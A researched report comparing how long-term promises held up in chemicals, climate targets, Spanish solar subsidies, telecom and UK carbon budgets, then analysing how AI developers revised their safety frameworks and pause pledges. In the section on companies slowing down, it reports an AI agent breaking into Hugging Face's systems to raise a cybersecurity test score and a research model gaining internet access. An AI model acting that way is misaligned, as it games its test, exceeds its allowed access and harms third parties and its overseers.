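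Fast-moving technology could also affect officials by making their departments grow. Civil Service World reports that Britain's science and technology department gained 1,550 staff in the year to late 2024, an increase of nearly 30%, so close to a quarter of its people were new to the department even if nobody had left. More than half of the extra staff came from a single other department, so many had government experience but may have known little about the promises they were taking over.

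### Technology as the source of instability

Almost all of this evidence concerns political or economic instability. Seiferling measured the risk of losing office, and Bonfiglioli and Gancia measured swings in output. The studies of American programmes and laws focused on who controlled Congress, and Akhtari and colleagues studied a change of mayor. Many of the studies in Ogami's review concern climate and energy, where technology matters, but they are about how politics affects policy, not whether faster innovation makes governments plan less far ahead.

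The referendum research comes closest to the question. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* suggests that, because policies last so long, new technology may do more than politics to end their effects. For example, a rule against some danger may stop mattering because people have removed the danger in another way. This is an inference from how rarely politics ended the policies, and the research did not measure technological change.

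Technology can change the effect of a law that politicians leave alone, a process the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls policy drift. In 1986 the US Congress required investigators to get a search warrant for recent e-mails held by a service provider, but not for messages more than 180 days old. Storage was expensive, and few people left mail on a provider's computer for that long. Providers later began to keep everything indefinitely, so the exception came to cover most of a person's correspondence. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for old messages too, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A researcher who counted only amendments and repeals would conclude that this part of the law was stable, although it protected much less of people's e-mail than before.

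A direct test would compare how soon Congress amended laws on fast-changing subjects, such as telecommunications, and laws on slow-changing subjects, such as inheritance, that the same earlier Congress had passed. The same elections would follow both sets of laws, so party politics alone could not explain a difference. Researchers would also have to record how much of each law's original effect remained, or they would count a law that technology had made ineffective as one that had lasted.

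## How long-term promises have fared in other industries

The oldest AI safety frameworks date from 2023, so few of their promises have come due. Companies and governments in other industries have made long-term promises for decades, and researchers have followed some of them to the end. These cases are a loose comparison for AI, because researchers tend to choose famous promises and spectacular failures.

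### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not restore its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that every member had to adopt.

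The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. A member had to work at reducing its waste, for example, but decided how much to reduce it. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled nobody in the 1990s. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

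American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. To compare members with similar non-members, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release.

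Toxic emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members did not, possibly because critics turned their attention to companies outside the programme. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, because the difference was no longer significant when they compared each company with itself over time.

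Members of the chemical industry's self-regulatory body seem to have benefited from it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. If joining such a programme earns a company trust whether or not it improves, that trust gives it no reason to improve.

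The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies more likely to join, which is doubtful because companies under that pressure may also improve their safety. It would make sense for a weak code to work better on accidents than on pollution, since an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

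The association later required members to have their headquarters and plants independently certified and to publish performance data, according to Quality Digest. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification, which became compulsory in 2005, had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement.

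A possible explanation for the result is that the auditors certified companies for having a system to manage safety and pollution, and a company can have such a system without polluting less. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Certification gave Responsible Care the checks, but nobody outside the industry could punish a member that failed to improve. An audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if it confirmed only that the developer had followed its own procedures.

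King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the operators' own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also small, and government regulation limited competition between its members. AI has few leading developers too, but they compete far harder.

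### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets usually include a number and a date, which Responsible Care lacked. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies worldwide that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It found that 633 (61%) met their target, 88 (9%) missed it, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it and never disclosed the outcome.

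Some of the companies that stopped reporting on their targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But among those that had promised to cut their total emissions, 63% would have missed the original target. If that share held for all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported a miss. The share might have been higher without the 2020 lockdowns, which cut many companies' emissions.

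Companies faced almost no consequences for missing a target. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these companies, and only 26 companies admitted the failure in their reports. The companies' environmental ratings and media coverage had improved when they announced the targets, but on average neither their ratings nor their share prices fell significantly after the failures.

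Shares in two of the companies that did attract coverage, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by about 4% and 6% over the following days, relative to what Jiang and colleagues would have expected. Two cases are weak evidence, but both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. If share prices fall only for companies that admit breaking a promise, other companies will learn not to disclose their failures.

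In countries that required companies to publish environmental information, 57% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere. Most of the gap came from targets that companies dropped. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may find it easier to drop a target than to miss one in public, or that companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately. In countries with a freer press, companies missed or dropped fewer targets.

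Companies also revise targets before they fall due. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Harvard database of climate targets at listed American companies. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of companies in the database that had set a target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target, 15% raised it, and the rest left its level unchanged. If companies revised targets only because they had learned more about how much they could cut emissions, upward revisions should not be so much rarer than downward ones.

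Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) covers 1,957 listed companies, 64% of which have a target of net zero emissions, meaning roughly that they would remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. But among the 50 largest, more have weakened or dropped targets than have strengthened them. Most of the weakening has happened since 2024, mainly at banks, other financial institutions and oil and gas companies. When a company keeps its target date but loosens its milestones, the change is harder for outsiders to notice than if it had abandoned the target.

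A company can also meet an emissions target for reasons unrelated to its promise, for example because it sold a factory or the local power grid got cleaner. Aldy and colleagues stress how hard it is to separate voluntary cuts from those that government policy would have caused anyway. The share of companies that met their targets because of their promises is therefore probably smaller than the 61% success rate.

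### Spain's guaranteed solar prices

Governments can bind themselves more strongly than companies can, but rapid technological change can make a promise so expensive that the government breaks it. Spain wanted about 400 megawatts of solar panels by 2010, so a 2007 decree guaranteed owners of new plants roughly €0.42 to €0.44 per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, several times the market price. The decree also protected plants already running from later price reviews.

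The guarantee had no effective limit on how many plants could claim it. Solar plants take months to build, while power stations of most other kinds take years, and panel makers were expanding quickly. *Financing Solar in Hard Times* (2009), a presentation that uses data from Spain's energy agency, compares the plan with what developers built:

| Year | Planned total (megawatts) | Actual total (megawatts) |
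|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 37 | 37 |
| 2005 | 56 | 58 |
| 2006 | 83 | 165 |
| 2007 | 129 | 720 |
| 2008 | 200 | 2,500–3,000 (estimate) |

By September 2007 developers had installed 344 megawatts in Spain, close to the limit meant to last until 2010, according to Greentech Media's *Spain the Solar Frontier No More*. The government spent about a year deciding what to do, and developers rushed to finish plants before the rules changed. In 2008 they added more than 2,600 megawatts, about half of the solar capacity installed worldwide that year, according to Greentech Media's *Spain's Renewable Energy Odyssey*.

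If a megawatt of panels produces 1,500 megawatt-hours a year, paying €0.42 per kilowatt-hour for the output of 400 megawatts would cost roughly €250 million a year. For 3,000 megawatts, the cost would be nearly €1.9 billion a year, or about €47 billion over 25 years, before subtracting the value of the electricity.

Spain's government at first changed the terms only for new plants. In September 2008 it cut the guaranteed price for their electricity by around 30% and capped how many could qualify each year. IJGlobal's *Setting sun* (2008) describes the end of the boom. In July 2010, with the public finances in crisis, the government announced a further 45% cut for new plants on open ground. IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies* reports that it was also considering a cap on how much electricity existing plants could sell. It imposed that cap at the end of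 the year, breaking its promise to owners who had already built. In 2013 and 2014 a new government abolished the guaranteed prices and instead gave existing plants a return of about 7.4% on standard costs. Many owners could no longer repay their loans.

Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example explains part of this. A solar plant costs very little to run once it is built, so the owner will keep it running even if the government cuts the price. The Socialist government that made the promise also made the first cuts to existing plants three years later, so a change of leadership cannot explain them.

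Technology was only one cause. Panel prices barely fell in the years before 2008 because refined silicon was scarce, then dropped by more than half over the next three years, partly because Spain had stopped buying. Cheaper panels later made the guarantees look extravagant, but most of the plants that lost money had paid the earlier, higher prices. Before that, technology had let the industry build far more, far faster, than the people who wrote the guarantee had imagined. A richer government might have kept the same promise, but Spain was in a deep recession, and its electricity system had a large debt because governments had kept consumer prices below cost.

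Germany offered similar guarantees but lowered the price for new plants on a schedule, and it later cut the price faster when more people built them. Existing plants kept the price they had been promised. Germany also had stronger public finances, so the comparison doesn't show how much this design mattered.

Spanish courts largely upheld the cuts, but foreign investors could take Spain to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an option Spanish owners did not have. Foreign investors filed about fifty claims, and tribunals awarded them well over €1 billion, though Spain contested the awards and the winners struggled for years to collect. The treaty gave some investors a way to seek compensation, but it did not stop Spain from breaking its promise.

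### Telephone companies in five countries

Telephone companies face the same risk as solar plants. Once a company has laid its cables, it can't dig them up and sell them abroad, so a government can force prices down to little more than running costs. A company that expects this will not lay the cables. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom dealt with this problem, and found that the industry could perform satisfactorily under many kinds of price regulation, provided that something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily.

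In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a Jamaican regulator with wide discretion held telephone prices down, investment dried up, and the state took over the company. In the late 1980s the government sold the company with a licence, enforceable in court, that promised shareholders a return of 17.5% to 20%, and investment recovered. But a company with a guaranteed return has little reason to cut its costs.

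*The Institutions of Regulation* takes from Levy and Spiller's work the lesson that the details of pricing rules matter mainly once a system restrains the people who apply them. Britain has no written constitution to stop Parliament from taking back what it has granted, and in 1984 it had little experience of regulating private utilities, yet investment in telecommunications jumped. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) attribute this to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several weaker safeguards. They conclude that the commitment held when regulators and officials changed, as long as changes of government were not long-lasting. This comes close to testing whether a commitment lasts because of the device that secures it or because of the patience of the people who made it, although they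 reasoned from one country's institutions and did not compare many cases.

British regulators also expected technology to make the service cheaper. They limited British Telecom's average price increases to inflation minus 3 percentage points from 1984, and the amount subtracted reached 7.5 points by 1993. At 4% inflation, prices could rise by up to 1% a year under the first limit but would have to fall by at least 3.5% under the later one. Spiller and Vogelsang interpret most of this tightening as a response to competition and falling costs, not as the government taking advantage of a company that could no longer leave. Britain had promised a procedure for changing the price every few years, which was much easier to honor as costs fell than Spain's promise of a price for 25 years.

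Five case studies can't show how much of the investment came from credible regulation. Privatisation, rising demand and new digital exchanges arrived at about the same time, and a government that intends to treat investors well is also more likely to let courts bind it.

### Britain's carbon budgets

A government can also try to bind its successors without signing a contract. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires a legal limit on national emissions for every five-year period, which Parliament must approve about twelve years in advance. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends a limit. The government may choose a different one, and both Houses of Parliament then vote, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains. At least two general elections will take place between the approval of a limit and the start of the period it covers.

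The UK's Climate Change Act passed the House of Commons almost unopposed in October 2008, with 465 MPs in favour and five Conservatives against, by Carbon Brief's count. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, had pressed the Labour government to legislate. The Act survived Labour's defeat in 2010 and the five Conservative prime ministers who followed, and emissions stayed within the first three carbon budgets.

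By 2026 the Conservatives had turned against the Climate Change Act. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal it if she becomes prime minister. Parliament nevertheless approved the seventh carbon budget six days before the Act's deadline. The House of Commons passed it on 24 June by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). The budget covers 2038 to 2042 and requires emissions about 87% below their 1990 level. Conservative attempts in the Lords to attach a statement of regret had failed the day before, according to ekavc's *Thinking through the UK's seventh carbon budget*.

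Setting a target on time is easier than funding it. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reported that the government was cutting the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence. The committee's news list, *Carbon budgets, targets and progress*, includes a warning from 18 November 2026 that weakening the rules on electric-car sales would put climate targets at risk.

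The Act works mainly through embarrassment and the courts. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and the government had to write better ones. No minister pays a fine if emissions exceed the limit. Any future Parliament can repeal the Act by a simple majority, so its survival depends on whether enough voters and businesses want to keep it.

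Nobody can say with confidence how much the Act itself reduced emissions. The 2008 recession, the closure of coal power stations and European rules all pushed emissions down during the first three budgets. As with the corporate targets, part of the success came from events that made the promise easier to keep. It will be harder to keep under the later budgets, which require changes to homes, cars and farms, or under a government elected on a promise to repeal the Act.

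### Paying executives to look further ahead

Companies can also try to make their leaders more patient instead of binding them, for example with the deferred pay that Haldane and Davies recommended.

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed became more valuable and more profitable, and invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees. The study used close votes because companies that choose long-term pay may already be patient, which makes the effect of the pay hard to isolate. A company where 51% of votes supported the proposal is probably much like one where 49% did, so later differences between them are probably due to the proposal.

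This is some of the best causal evidence in any of these cases, but it comes from companies whose shareholders were about evenly split, and it measures value and investment instead of promises.

Pay tied directly to social or environmental goals comes closer to a promise. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that 12% of S&P 500 companies used such goals in executives' pay by 2004 and 37% by 2013, and that the practice was more common in polluting industries. After companies adopted the goals, their emissions fell and their measured long-term orientation rose. But companies chose when to adopt them, and a company that already planned to cut emissions would have good reason to reward its managers for doing so.

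The timing of pay also seems to matter. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen reported in 2017 that companies slowed investment in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were due to become available for sale. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's prospects in those quarters. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Moqi Groen-Xu similarly found that companies produced more influential patents when their chief executives had more years left on their contracts. Both studies support the view that an executive's own horizon affects long-term decisions. Neither examined whether a longer contract would make an executive keep a promise that put the company at a disadvantage to a competitor.

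### Which features went with kept promises

| Promise | Outside check | Cost of breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None at first, then certification of management systems | Possible expulsion, which nobody suffered in the 1990s | No faster fall in emissions than at non-members, and possibly fewer accidents |
| Climate targets for 2020 | Mostly companies' own reports | Almost none | 61% met, 9% missed, 31% dropped |
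| Spanish solar prices | Courts and, for foreigners, arbitration | Damages, years later | Government cut payments to existing plants |
| British telephone regulation | Regulator and courts | Legal challenge | Commitment held and investment rose |
| British carbon budgets | Independent committee and courts | Embarrassment and orders to write new plans | First three met, with repeal now a live threat |

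Outside checks did little by themselves. Responsible Care's auditors examined procedures rather than results, and disclosure laws for climate targets were associated with more targets disappearing. Checks probably help when they measure the result and somebody can act on it, as the nuclear regulator could. Making a promise legally binding helps more, but only while the promise stays affordable. Spain's guarantee was far more binding than any company's climate target, and the government still broke it when the bill grew to several times what it had planned.

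People who would lose from a broken promise can defend it, as pensioners do. Spanish solar owners were numerous and angry, but they lost to the much larger number of people who paid electricity bills. Corporate climate targets have no such defenders, because no identifiable person is worse off when one company misses its target. AI safety promises have much the same problem, because they are meant to protect the public at large.

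Britain's telephone rules limited how expensive the promise could become, which enforcement alone doesn't do. The regulator could adjust the price cap at set reviews as costs fell, and Germany's falling solar prices had a similar effect. An AI developer that promised to run a fixed list of tests on every model would be in Spain's position if it began releasing models ten times as often. If it promised instead to spend a set share of its budget on testing, the cost would rise only as the company grew, but someone outside the company would need to check the figures, as with Britain's price cap.

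None of this evidence cleanly isolates the effect of one feature. Countries with independent courts also tend to have stable politics and cheaper borrowing, and companies with easy targets are more willing to publish them. The closest thing to an experiment is Responsible Care, which added outside certification in 2005 and kept most of its code the same. Emissions and accidents at member companies did not detectably change.

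## What AI developers have done with their safety commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, to guard the weights of unreleased models and to report what their models could and could not do. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. As with the chemical industry's code in the 1990s, much of the wording was vague, and the White House created no way to check who was complying.

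### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats or paid outsiders who found flaws. It answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

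The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 develop few models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A high score does not prove that the promise worked, because a company may have tested its models for dangers before it promised to. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making such commitments, what they did about each one and whether they would have acted differently without the promise.

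### What the safety frameworks oblige companies to do

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare companies with what AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each point would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Each of these promises was acceptable to at least one company, though making all of them at once could be a greater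 burden than any company has yet accepted.

Many of the promises are so vague that they are hard to break. Companies qualified major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They graded only the written frameworks, so a company with a weak one may still be careful in practice.

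The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", some of them citing what competitors might do. For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

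Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Reviewers with other views might well have given different grades. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

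### Comparing the old wording with the new

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) systematically compares successive versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could still be found, along with anything the companies had published to explain their revisions. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 entries, each for an old commitment or a new one.

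For every commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it into another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly they were obliged to act, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a bad result. For example, replacing "must" with "may" was material, but correcting grammar was not.

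Zhu then checked whether a reader of only the company's own explanation would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. Companies had explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. A reader could fully identify 140 of them (36%). For another 134 (34%), the company named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. It did not mention the remaining 118 (30%) at all. Zhu counts the last two groups together as "silent", which gives the headline figure of 64%.

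Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) loosened a commitment by weakening, removing or moving it. Companies made 70% of these changes silently, in Zhu's broad sense, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that companies had explained.

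Google DeepMind defined a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version of the threshold refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its commitments kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its 12-item list of changes did not mention this.

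The revisions differ a great deal from company to company:

| Revision | Commitments in old version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
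| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 42 to 48 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation published |

The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta. If these count as strengthening, the share of changes that loosened a framework falls from 75% to 48%. But a new promise does not necessarily make up for a dropped one. By this count, a company that added ten reporting duties and dropped a promise to pause would have strengthened its framework.

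Longer explanations did little to help readers find the changes. Companies that listed more separate items left fewer changes unmentioned, although eight revisions are too few to be sure of this. The most useful account was a marked-up copy showing every edit. The one Anthropic published when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries omitted two of them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

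### How far to trust the count

No independent human checked Zhu's coding. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. The later checks also used Claude models, which may share the first model's blind spots. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, with the hypothesis in mind.

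In a test on 50 entries, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it loosened or strengthened the commitment, scoring between 0.92 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether an explanation was full or partial. The finding that most changes loosened commitments is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. The finding that companies never mentioned 30% of changes is also fairly reliable.

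A few of Zhu's counting rules raise the figures. When a change tightened a commitment in one way and loosened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Leaving those changes out lowers the 75% figure to 70%. Splitting one promise into three also raises the number of silent changes. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead of by commitment, the silent share fell from 64% to 49%.

Zhu had no other industry for comparison and could not say whether these figures are high. The corporate climate targets in the Harvard database offer a rough comparison. Roughly three-quarters of the revisions that changed a target's level lowered it. A clause in a safety framework differs from an emissions target, but AI developers do not look unusually quick to loosen their promises.

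Zhu also does not claim that companies hide changes on purpose. People who write lists of changes tend to summarise revisions by theme, which would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why loosened commitments go unmentioned more often. An organisation that wants to look good would describe what it has added and leave out what it has dropped, but so would employees who are proud of their new policies.

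### Promises that depend on rivals

Of the revisions in the table, OpenAI's in April 2025 and Anthropic's in February 2026 loosened earlier promises the most. Each left only nine commitments materially unchanged. Both companies made their own actions depend on what their competitors did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When OpenAI announced the new version, it wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

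If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a comparable model that stops 50%, a user who wants dangerous help can go to the rival. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then prevent less harm than before, which is the best argument for the clause. But if every developer had a similar clause, the least careful one could loosen the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues give the same warning about companies that measure their risk against competitors'. The public admission is the most valuable of the four conditions because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other three.

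Anthropic's safety policy has allowed for rivals' behavior since 2023, and GovAI traces how the company kept widening that allowance. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started with strict safeguards and relaxed them if rivals were careless.

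In its announcement, Anthropic cited ambiguous tests of danger and unattainable safeguards. In the policy itself, it gave a different reason, which it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

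The company replaced its promise to pause with three narrower ones:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
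- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one of them is careless. If five competitors each have an 80% chance of making a strong safety case, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five do is only about 33%. The bar for "highly capable" is also high, since a model must be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic judges the evidence itself and expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure which situation it is in.

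Anthropic's reasoning is sound only if a company that holds back just lets someone else cause a disaster, and models of AI races differ on whether that is true. GovAI accepts that the problem is real but argues that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. It also points out that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Publishing a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

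Anthropic kept all the protections it already had, and its new risk reports also cover some models that it uses only internally.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

Companies have also paused training when no law or contract required it. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It restarted with no live internet access for frontier training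 and a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks. Amodei also announced that the company would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

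At the pace METR measured that month, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 9% behind in the length of tasks its models can do, and after six weeks it would be about 30% behind. Anthropic probably loses less ground, because its smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The pause on releases may hurt Anthropic more than the training delay, since its revenue has to grow quickly to pay for its computing.

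The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. It also reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. Anthropic dropped its broad ban but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though it lost a contract over them.

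These decisions show that some companies will make sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep their promises, because the companies chose to slow down at the time and nobody could have counted on it beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns that summer were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

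### Offers to slow down together, and a lawsuit

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing in some circumstances. The Future of Life Institute found that every such statement came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

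Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down," said Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University. An offer to stop if everyone else stops requires no sacrifice while the others are unlikely to agree, so it reveals little about whoever makes it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

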